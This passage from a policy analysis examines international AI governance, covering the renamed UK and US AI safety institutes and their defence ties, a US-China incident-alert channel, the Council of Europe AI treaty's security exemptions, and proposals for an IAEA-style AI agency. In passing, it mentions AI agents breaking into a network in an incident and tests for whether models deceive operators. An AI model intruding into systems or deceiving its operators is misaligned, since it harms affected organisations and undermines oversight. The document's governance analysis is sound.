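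The paper does not ban military work, exclude it from the institute's scope or pledge peaceful use. Instead, a short passage on national security says the institute will draw on the "defence and national security community" when it assesses such risks. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute also took over an earlier government taskforce's advisory board, which already included national security figures.

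The institute has little formal power. Ministers said it would not regulate companies, decide whether they could release a model, or certify any model as safe. It also depends on the companies' goodwill, because it cannot test a model without access.

The US Department of Commerce announced its own AI safety institute on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. The law firm Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) lists the institute's tasks, which include writing standards for testing models, authenticating AI-generated content, reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy. None of these tasks is military, but the list doesn't rule out working with armed forces, and the institute was working with them about a year later.

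The two institutes and eight counterparts launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes members as "technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety", which does not exclude institutes with defence partners.

### Defence partners and new names

The day before the network's launch, the American institute announced a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists its first members as the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications; the Department of Energy, with ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The institute chairs the taskforce, whose members develop tests together, assess risks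 and attack models to find weaknesses. Their work covers areas including nuclear, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity and "conventional military capabilities".

The tests of conventional military capabilities are the clearest departure from a civilian remit. A scope exclusion like the UN Panel's would forbid them, even if the testers only wanted to know whether a foreign army could exploit an American model. NIST does not explain what the tests involve, but it says the taskforce should help maintain American leadership in AI and stop adversaries from misusing American technology. The tests could serve both aims, and could also help American forces choose a model. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

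Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the country's institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that the institute would assess risks with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, starting with subjects such as AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

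In June 2025 US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said it would concentrate on "demonstrable risks", naming cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and investigate foreign influence through "adversaries' AI systems" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast, *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2025). CAISI stayed inside NIST and became industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI, according to a NIST presentation (2025).

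The International Network of AI Safety Institutes was the last to drop "safety" from its name. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) reports that the British institute called this a "re-focus" on long-term priorities, chiefly testing methods.

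### What changed besides the names

| Body | New name | Work | Partners | Staff and home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | AI Security Institute (February 2025) | Focus on bias dropped, crime added | Defence laboratory and Home Office | New criminal misuse team; moved to the Cabinet Office in 2026 |
| US institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (June 2025) | Priority for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for adversaries' AI | Defence and intelligence agencies since November 2024 | Still in NIST |
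| International network | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) | Little visible change | Same ten members | Britain became coordinator |

The American and British institutes were already concerned with national security before they were renamed. The American institute brought in the Department of Defense under President Biden, more than six months before the Trump administration changed its name. The British institute's founding paper put dual-use capabilities first on its list of tests, which gives some support to the 2025 statement by its chair, Ian Hogarth, that the institute had focused on security from the start.

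Kyle went further and said that the institute's work "won't change". This is hard to reconcile with his ministry's announcement, because the institute had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the subjects it would test in 2023. But the change may be smaller than the announcement implied. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, which is broad enough to include harms unrelated to national security.

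The network was already doing the work that its later name describes. In July 2025 its members met in Vancouver and published the results of their third joint testing exercise, which covered AI agents (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. Australia and Canada also published a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content.

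It is harder to tell whether the institutes now publish less. The British institute said in 2023 that it would share results with other countries where it could do so "safely, securely and appropriately", so it never promised to publish everything. It still publishes some findings under its new name, including its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, but outsiders cannot know what share of its findings these are.

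Each government could make these changes without anyone else's consent, whereas CERN's members would need one another's consent to lift its ban on military work. Kyle announced Britain's changes in a speech, and Lutnick announced the American ones in a statement. If the institutes had promised in 2023 to stay out of military matters only in a policy paper or press release, a later minister could have dropped the promise just as quickly.

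### The case for security ties

To find out whether a model could help someone build a chemical or nuclear weapon, testers have to know which steps are difficult and whether the model's answers about those steps are right. Governments classify much of this knowledge. The British founding paper argues that, for this reason, only governments can run tests on national security. The American taskforce can draw on laboratories of the Department of Energy, which is responsible for the country's nuclear warheads.

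This is a good argument for consulting defence scientists, but it does not require an institute to serve the armed forces or test how useful a model would be in battle. A testing institute could accept CERN's ban on military work and still ask a defence laboratory to check a model's answers about nerve agents, provided the purpose was to keep these weapons from criminals. A scope exclusion would also permit this, at least as the UN Panel interprets it, because the Panel treats misuse by private groups as a civilian matter.

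Supporters can also argue that companies are more willing to open their models to an official body that knows how to keep secrets. CAISI's role as industry's main contact for testing fits this argument. On the day Britain renamed its institute, it also announced an agreement with Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would keep working with the institute, but the agreement was mainly about using AI in public services. Security ties may make access easier to keep, but the leading companies had already promised the British taskforce priority access to their models in 2023, before it became the institute and long before the partnership with the defence laboratory.

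Political survival is a third reason. A Democratic administration created the American institute, and the Republican administration that followed favoured deregulation. The institute stayed in NIST, and its security taskforce kept growing. Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) interprets Britain's change as a move to align with the new American priorities. Shortly before Britain renamed its institute, both governments had refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI at a summit in Paris.

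In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the British institute, and distributed its work among other departments, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, along with responsibility for AI strategy. Ministers may have moved it there because they valued its security work, but they could equally have wanted control of AI policy in general. The same reorganisation created an AI taskforce whose aims include growth and better public services.

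### The case against

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected to the British partnership with the defence laboratory. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (Khlaaf, 2025), she warned that superficial tests "under the banner of security" could lead to models being approved for military use before they were ready. Attackers can exploit weaknesses in such models and might extract sensitive data used to train them. She wanted evaluators to be independent of industry partnerships.

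Khlaaf gave no example of a careless test by the institute, which had only just announced the partnership. But secrecy would make such a test hard to discover. If the institute found a model unsafe for soldiers, the finding might be classified. The public would then have to trust both the institute and the ministry that wanted the model. Companies could add to the problem, because the institute needs their permission to test their products and planned from the start to borrow some of their staff.

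Other critics were more concerned about rights. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from the government institute's scope (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact argued that transparency and security reinforce each other. He told UKTN that if the government stopped examining the data used to train models, it would leave decisions about that data to the largest internet platforms (*AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards*, 2025).

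The Home Office partnership makes Birtwistle's objection more serious. Police and immigration officers use technology on people who have little chance to refuse, and biased software can lead them to stop or detain the wrong person. The institute has given up its focus on bias and now works with the department responsible for policing and immigration. Research on child abuse images protects victims and need not threaten anyone's rights. But if the joint work extended to tools for the police, the institute would have reason to look for the bias that ministers told it to leave aside.

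The government team with the best access to unreleased models no longer treats bias as a priority, so outsiders may learn of a model's biases only after companies have sold it. Others in government may still study bias, and ministers did not say that the institute would ignore privacy, which was also on the 2023 list.

The claim that security ties narrow membership has less support. The network has had the same ten members since its launch: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Governments settled this list before any of the name changes. Germany and Italy signed the network's founding document in Seoul in May 2024 and were possible members, but American ministers announced in September that Kenya would complete the group, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Kenya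 is the only African member, and the Australian government did not list it among the attendees at the Vancouver meeting.

China was missing from the network from the beginning, although it had attended the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* notes. The later changes make China less likely to join, though they did not exclude it. China has little reason to share test methods with an American institute that looks for foreign influence in adversaries' AI. The other members would also hesitate to show Chinese officials how they find weaknesses in their own companies' models.

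### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the Bletchley summit also agreed to produce a scientific report on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report. The Report was separate from the testing institutes and began with a wider group of countries. China attended the summit and so could take part in the Report, but it had no similar route into the network of institutes.

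Britain chose Yoshua Bengio, who now also co-chairs the UN Panel, to lead the writing of the Report. The British founding paper set out a plan for leading academics to draft it, supported by an advisory panel with a representative from each country at the summit. The paper does not say who would choose the academics. This plan gave governments a formal advisory role, whereas the UN Panel has no government representatives. The Report's arrangement therefore gives more influence over the text to states, but only to those that Britain had invited to the summit.

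The British plan made no exception for military uses of AI. It described the subject as the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and said the summary of research was to contain no recommendations on policy or regulation. An invited group of governments could commission such a review without deciding whether it should cover military uses, but two years later the whole UN membership did decide, and excluded them from the Panel's work. The Report was therefore freer than the Panel to examine military uses, though the plan did not require it to.

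Britain's institute was to house the Report's secretariat, and its research was to inform the text, which tied an international document to a national body with defence connections. This need not bias the authors, who were to summarise the best existing research, but they can use only what they are allowed to print. If testing institutes learn more from classified work and publish less of what they learn, a public summary of the science will miss some of the most serious risks.

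### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to discuss these risks directly, outside the network and the UN. In September 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said Washington was open to talking about "shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. On 20 September he proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that the talks left out American controls on chip exports.

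Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on the alert system when they met at the White House that month. Trump also said he was reluctant to add safeguards, because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent gave more detail. He said a new dialogue on "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI, would guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents to each other. Bessent said the dialogue would advance when Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, during a summit of Pacific countries on 18 and 19 November.

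The channel is an arrangement between two governments for their own security, and a non-military limit would make it much less useful. If AI agents like those in the OpenAI incident entered a Chinese power company's network, Beijing might mistake the break-in for an American military attack. Beijing would need to ask Washington about it at once, before anyone knew who or what was responsible. If the channel were reserved for civilian incidents, the two sides would have to establish who or what was responsible before they could use it.

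For the channel to work, governments would need to agree on what counts as a serious incident, and Bessent offered no definition in the remarks that The Straits Times reported. A company might not tell its government about an incident promptly. A government might stay silent if a warning would expose a secret programme or show its rival how to break into the same systems. Without inspectors like the IAEA's, the channel would rely on each side to report its own failures.

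The dialogue also excludes most countries. An American or Chinese model could harm a third country that never heard about the warning one government sent the other. The shared reporting system that Bengio proposed to the Security Council could include such countries. A channel between two governments could start sooner, because they have fewer details to agree on than 193 would, but it could also close as soon as either lost interest, since nobody else has a say in it.

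The United States and China could tell each other how they check whether a model deceives its operators without revealing much that would help an attacker. Detailed tests for biological weapons are harder to share, because the questions and correct answers may themselves contain dangerous knowledge. CAISI works with defence and intelligence agencies on such tests, so its officials would need to separate what they can show China from what they cannot.

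### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States and nine partners signed an agreement to protect the technology behind AI from rivals. The US State Department lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Early reports counted nine governments including the United States, among them EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which relied on the Financial Times. InternetUA's *9 країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), also based on the Financial Times, omits Singapore from the list. It reports that Jacob Helberg, an American official, expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

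The agreement, called the San Francisco Declaration, is part of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories treat economic security as fundamental to national security. They promise to protect infrastructure such as ports, energy networks and communications systems, as well as sensitive technology, including software and know-how, that could give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage. Five proposed working groups would turn these aims into joint projects.

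The Declaration does not name China, as Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) points out, but its language on economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers fits American complaints about China. Chinese state media took the language as aimed at China. Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and of blockading the AI supply chain.

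A non-military commitment would make little sense in an agreement that protects technology partly because of its military value. The Declaration also covers ordinary civilian goods, because a chip factory or a port becomes a security matter if an adversary could use it to gain a military advantage or disrupt the economy. WAICO takes the opposite approach and treats AI as civilian unless someone gives it a military purpose. India and the United Arab Emirates signed the Declaration and stayed out of WAICO, but the two camps overlap slightly. Kazakhstan joined both WAICO and the American-led AI Opportunity Partnership, which 35 economies signed at a Pax Silica summit in June, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*.

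Six of the ten signatories also belong to the testing network: Australia, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their governments now cooperate on measuring what AI models can do and on keeping the underlying technology from rivals. The two activities remain formally separate, but officials may find it hard to treat testing as neutral science when their ministers describe AI as an asset to guard.

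The Declaration's practical effect is uncertain. Bean reports complaints that Pax Silica is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In March 2026 the State Department announced plans to give the initiative's fund $250 million. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of that Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also planned to spend up to $50 million on a cargo-checking system, starting in Panama, that would combine customs declarations with shipping records and use AI to assess risks. Shippers the system wrongly rated as risky could face delays, and the proposal leaves open how companies would correct such errors.

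The Declaration and the dialogue with Beijing can coexist because they deal with different issues. The United States wants to warn China about dangerous incidents while denying it some of the technology needed to compete. The September talks left out chip controls, which kept the dispute over them from blocking the alert system.

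## The Council of Europe AI treaty and the national security exemption

The Council of Europe's AI treaty concerns how governments use AI on people, for example when border guards stop a traveller because an AI camera system has misidentified her. The treaty leaves out national defence entirely and lets states exempt activities that protect national security.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, has 46 member states and oversees the European Convention on Human Rights. On 5 September 2024, in Vilnius, it opened for signature its Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) describes the convention as the first binding international treaty on AI. States that ratify it must make sure that AI respects the human rights they have already promised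 to protect, but the treaty creates no new ones. They must also take practical steps such as assessing risks and giving people a way to complain.

### Article 3, clause by clause

Paragraph 1(a) covers public authorities and private actors working on their behalf, such as a company that runs a service under contract to a public body. States must apply the whole treaty to both. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) defines a public authority as any public body at any level, including a municipal one. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, though the European Court of Human Rights could consult it.

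Paragraph 1(b) deals with all other private companies. A state must "address" the risks of their AI, either by applying the treaty's principles to the companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

Under the national security exemption in paragraph 2, a state "shall not be required to apply" the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests. The "understanding" is that these activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect the state's democratic institutions and processes. The exemption is optional, so a government may still apply the treaty to its intelligence services.

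Paragraph 3 exempts research and development on systems that are not yet available for use. A laboratory that trains a face-recognition model on stored pictures would normally be outside the treaty. If it tested the model on passengers in a railway station, the test could interfere with their privacy, so the treaty would apply.

Paragraph 4 unconditionally excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the treaty. The drafters took this wording from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, so the exclusion reflects an old limit on the organisation rather than a decision about AI. According to the explanatory report, international law still covers AI in national defence.

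### How much the condition adds

Paragraph 2 requires security agencies to respect human rights law to benefit from the exemption, and the treaty sets no such condition for armies. But human rights law binds armies anyway, and under Article 21 nothing in the treaty reduces anyone's existing rights. The condition therefore mostly repeats duties that states already have.

The treaty sets up a Conference of the Parties, where the states that have ratified it meet and can make recommendations on how to interpret and apply the text. One government could ask there whether another's surveillance programme meets the condition attached to the national security exemption, but it would have no similar basis for raising a military programme.

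However, the treaty does not assign anyone to check that the condition is met. States must report to the Conference on what they do under paragraph 1, but this requirement does not cover exempt security activities. They must also set up independent oversight bodies, but these only check compliance with the treaty's obligations. The treaty also does not name anyone to decide whether an activity really relates to national security. In practice the government would decide first, and a national court might review its decision.

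Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption". The phrase leaves out the paragraph's condition but fairly describes how the paragraph is likely to work.

### One face-recognition system, three users

Suppose the treaty is in force in a country whose army installs cameras at the gates of its bases to compare faces with a list of wanted people. Because this is a matter of national defence, the treaty does not protect a visitor whom the guards wrongly detain. She can go to court under national law or the European Convention on Human Rights, but the treaty does not oblige the army to document the system or tell her how it works. The exclusion depends on the subject, not on who does the work, so a contractor running the cameras for the army would also be outside the treaty. Soldiers who used the cameras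 to help find a missing child would arguably be inside it.

The army then passes the cameras to the border force, which uses them to find people with entry bans. The border force is a public authority doing ordinary work, so the whole treaty applies:

- Under Article 16, the state must have measures to assess and monitor the risks to people's rights. Where appropriate, these include testing a system before its first use.
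- Articles 10 and 11 require protection against discrimination and protection of personal data.
- Under Article 14, a traveller whom officers turn away must be able to get enough information to contest the decision, and to complain to a competent authority.
- Article 26 requires an independent body with the powers and resources to oversee compliance.

If the army had classified its test results, the border force might struggle to meet these duties and would have to test the cameras again.

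If the intelligence service added a list of suspected foreign spies to the same cameras, the state could exempt searches against that list from the treaty. According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the exemption applies only as far as an activity relates to national security, so searches for people with entry bans would remain covered. A traveller would therefore have rights under the treaty only if the entry-ban list produced the match, and officers might not tell her which list did.

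Finally, the city police use the cameras to look for thieves. According to the explanatory report, the treaty covers ordinary policing, including work on "threats to public security", as long as national security is not at stake. The police therefore have the same duties as the border force had when it searched for people with entry bans, and a person they wrongly stop has the same remedies. A terrorism investigation is harder to classify, because many governments would say it concerns both public and national security.

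Article 14 requires these remedies only where a state's other international obligations require them, and only in ways consistent with its own legal system. The treaty creates no international court or complaints body.

| Use of the cameras | Council of Europe treaty | Remedies under the treaty | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army guards its bases | Outside, paragraph 4 | None | Outside if the use is exclusively military |
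| Border force looks for people with entry bans | Covered, paragraph 1(a) | Information, a way to contest the decision, complaint | Covered |
| Intelligence service looks for spies at the border | State may exempt it, paragraph 2 | None if the state exempts it | Security use exempt |
| City police look for thieves | Covered, paragraph 1(a) | Information, a way to contest the decision, complaint | Covered, with a ban on most live use in public places |

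### The EU AI Act's exclusion

The EU AI Act, the European Union's own law on AI, also dates from 2024. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. The Act would not cover the cameras while only the army used them, but it would once the border force used them to enforce entry bans.

The two texts differ most on systems with mixed uses. Under the treaty, whether the exemption applies depends on each activity. Under the Act, a company that sells one product to both an army and a police force must make the product meet the Act's requirements, because its purpose is not exclusively military. The army's own use stays exempt. The Act therefore gives some protection already when the product is designed and sold.

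The Act is also stricter on the police. It bans them from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding kidnapping victims or preventing a terrorist attack. City police could not, for example, scan a shopping street for thieves. The treaty only requires a state to assess whether it needs such a ban.

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act treats defence and national security alike and does not repeat the treaty's condition about human rights law. The omission probably matters little, since the European Convention on Human Rights binds every EU country.

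### Who asked for the exemptions

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act excluded only AI for military purposes. Member states then won a wider exclusion for all security, intelligence and defence uses, arguing that the EU's founding treaty makes national security each country's own responsibility.

The same disagreement shaped the Council of Europe treaty, whose first draft covered national security. The Council of the EU's *Draft Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (October 2022) set out two possible mandates for the EU's negotiators. Option A accepted that the treaty would cover national security but noted that this was the member states' responsibility. Under Option B, the negotiators would seek to match the treaty's scope to the AI Act's, which meant removing national security. The final treaty is closer to Option B. Hoxtell, whose account draws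 largely on interviews, reports that the Commission never received a mandate to include national security. Digital Watch's *EU challenges US-led bid to exclude private sector* reports that the Commission supported excluding systems developed exclusively for national security and defence.

The United States argued that the treaty should cover national security. According to Hoxtell, American officials thought that countries with poor human rights records, such as China, could then join only if they accepted limits on their security services. They also worried that an exemption would set a bad example if the treaty became a global standard. The second reason is stronger, because any state that has ratified the treaty could keep China out with or without the exemption. Under Article 31 of the final text, a country that took no part in the negotiations can join only by invitation, and every state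 that has ratified must agree.

The Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies by default. The United States said it could accept binding rules only for public uses of AI. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty* lists Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom as also seeking to limit the treaty to public bodies. The final text lets states exempt their security agencies and choose how far to regulate companies.

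### Objections and the closed drafting group

Civil society groups objected to the exemption before the text was final. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023) pointed out that human rights treaties already let governments restrict some rights to protect national security, but only through clear laws and only as far as is necessary and proportionate. ECNL argued that a treaty covering the same rights had no reason to exempt national security entirely.

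In March 2024 a coalition repeated the demand. ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024) asked governments to reject blanket exemptions for national security and defence and to make the treaty cover companies and public bodies equally. The free-expression group ARTICLE 19 joined the coalition, and its *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs* warned that the security exemption left room for human rights abuses.

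By then these groups had been excluded from the drafting group for more than a year. Governments had restricted it to states in January 2023. The United States had proposed this, according to a Euractiv report cited in Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process*. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, CAIDP, protested that it had already spent more than two years on the treaty. Officials told Hoxtell that a smaller group would work faster and that leaks had made it hard for governments to speak frankly. The group's documents were classified, so organisations could not share them with their own members for comment.

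Observers from 68 civil society and industry bodies could attend the wider committee's meetings and comment on the drafts it circulated, though they had little time to comment. Hoxtell credits civil society with the condition in paragraph 2 and the requirement for impact assessments. The assessments are more useful because they create practical duties, but security agencies do not have to carry them out.

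The EU's data protection supervisor had better access. On 13 October 2022, the day member states were due to discuss Options A and B, it gave an opinion on the EU's mandate. It later had representatives in the EU's delegation, which had no mandate to bring national security into the treaty.

### Signatures and ratifications

By early December 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the treaty. Albania became the 21st signatory in June, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay among the signatories from outside the Council of Europe. Six other non-European participants in the negotiations, including Australia and Mexico, had not signed. Georgia has signed both this treaty and the WAICO agreement.

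Only two signatories had ratified the treaty by 26 November 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May (Council of Europe (2026)), and Bosnia and Herzegovina did so on 28 October, according to the treaty office's log, *Recent Changes for Treaties* (Council of Europe, 2026). The log lists no further ratifications in November up to the 26th.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counted only toward the five, and the treaty had two of the five ratifications and one of the three from member states. The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if three more member states had ratified in December 2026, it would not have taken effect until 1 April 2027.

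The exemptions will be hard to change. An amendment needs approval from the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers and acceptance by every state that has ratified. Article 34 also forbids reservations, except one for federal states, so a government cannot widen the exemptions for itself when it joins. The EU, Norway and Ukraine have made declarations about private companies or the territory the treaty covers, but none mentions national security or defence.

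The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of national legislators, has focused on companies. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Assembly called on member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratify it, and that it expects progress over time as the Conference, the treaty's supervisory body, interprets the text. The Conference could interpret national security narrowly, but its recommendations would not be binding.

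### Does leaving out the military protect civil liberties?

Supporters of the exclusion can argue that it keeps the military out of civilian bodies. If the treaty covered defence, defence ministries would want a say in the meetings that interpret it. They might press for more secrecy and weaker remedies, which could also affect civilian uses. This worry is reasonable, because governments drafted the treaty in a closed group even though defence was outside the organisation's remit.

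But Article 3 does not keep armies separate from civilian agencies. In the example, the army gives its cameras to the border force and the police without breaching the treaty. It could also search a police database for military purposes, and the treaty would not cover the search. Keeping them separate would require a rule on what they may share.

Critics of the exemptions argue that they remove protection where surveillance is heaviest. None of these critics measured how surveillance divides between security agencies, police and companies, and some campaigners held that most of the risk came from the private sector. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that the national security exemption removes protection where people are least able to protect themselves. Unlike someone the police stop in the street, a person on an intelligence watch list usually does not know about it, so a general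 right to go to court is of little use to her. The treaty's main practical contribution is to make governments document their systems and give people information, and paragraph 2 lets security agencies avoid both.

Secrecy is a weaker justification for the national security exemption than it seems, because Article 14 already lets a state restrict who sees its documents. The state can give them only to bodies authorized to see them, and to the person affected only "where appropriate". An intelligence service could therefore have documented its face-recognition system for a judge with security clearance without publishing anything, much as a factory can satisfy chemical weapons inspectors without revealing its formulas.

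The argument that excluding national security from the treaty protects civil liberties is therefore weak. The argument for excluding defence is somewhat better, because covering it would have required the Council of Europe to depart from its own Statute, and because governments discuss military AI in other forums. But those forums offer nothing to a civilian whom an army wrongly identifies, who would still depend on older human rights law.

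## Proposals for an international AI agency

The Council of Europe's treaty covers how governments treat people when using AI, but it creates no agency that could inspect a data centre or stop a dangerous project. Several groups of researchers have proposed such an agency. They disagree about how it should deal with armed forces, and one detailed European plan does not address them.

In spring 2023, OpenAI co-founders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever called for a body like the IAEA to oversee superintelligence, meaning AI that is much more capable than people at all mental tasks (Klein and Patrick, 2024). Few concrete drafts existed that November, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a moratorium on dangerous AI development, with principles taken from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties.

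### A "CERN for AI"

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), a plan written for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes a European laboratory that would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI.

The founding members would be European countries and Canada. Others could later buy a partial membership that gave them access only to less sensitive work. The laboratory would need €30–35 billion in its first three years, about €25 billion of it for data centres. The EU, member governments and companies would pay most of this, and the laboratory could also earn money by licensing models and renting out spare computing capacity.

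The laboratory would own its models and publish the less dangerous ones for anyone to use. It would license riskier models to vetted companies and run the most dangerous ones itself, so that customers could use them without getting a copy. The public would see safety assessments and learn what the models could do, even during training, but the most sensitive research would stay secret. A member that shared technology without permission could lose its vote, its access and finally its membership. The plan does not include outside inspections or the use of force.

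The plan uses CERN's name but does not adopt its ban on military work. It does not exclude armed forces or provide for inspecting them, so a defence contractor in a member country could apparently license a model. Much of the laboratory's structure comes from ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA, which gives its programme directors unusual freedom. Petropoulos and colleagues expect some research, for instance on cybersecurity, to have offensive uses. They propose doing that work in-house under tight security, which protects it from spies but does not limit how member governments use it.

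They also reject CERN's legal form, because a treaty would take too long. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a research partnership that the EU creates under its own law. One such partnership, for supercomputers, was running ten months after it was proposed. A ban on military work could go into the founding law, but it would presumably be easier to repeal than CERN's.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Other proposals would leave AI with the companies that build it but subject them to inspection. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that limits on developing and deploying advanced AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

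In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2025) proposes starting with national rules that would require companies to assess risks, get approval in advance and report how their data centres are used. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these rules, working up in phases to audits and inspections of data centres. A separate agreement on chips would be the counterpart of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

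Miles Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* describes an agency that would track the supply of AI chips to locate the biggest data centres. Its inspectors would check that no chips had gone missing and that nobody had smuggled out a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on a thumb drive. They would also audit the AI systems against safety and security standards.

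An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would still have to decide how to treat armed forces. The IAEA's safeguards leave out the weapons programmes of the five recognised nuclear powers, and an AI agency with the same rule would probably exempt the American and Chinese armed forces. The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts no member, but it bans the weapons completely, so its inspectors look for something that no member may have. An AI agency would have to allow most military uses of AI while detecting forbidden uses that run on the same computers.

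Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026) proposes an organisation that would deal only with civilian AI, so military uses would need separate treaties. The organisation would have WAICO's name but far greater powers than the agreement signed in Shanghai grants, including setting binding safety standards and monitoring compliance. States would have equal standing in its main assembly, and richer members would finance a fund to transfer technology to poorer ones. Affected communities and AI developers would sit on an advisory council alongside governments.

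*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty that sets a threshold of computing power, above which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. Its authors' summary, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, leaves enforcement to governments, which would pause a model's development if necessary. The proposal suggests that an international institution carry out the inspections, since states would be less suspicious of it than of one another.

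### A treaty to stop superintelligence

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which contains a 15-article draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that fears superintelligence would cause human extinction. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

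An Executive Council would govern the treaty and fund its regular budget. At first only the United States and China would sit on it, and it would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work, but either government could veto its decisions. Other countries could join the treaty without a seat on the Council.

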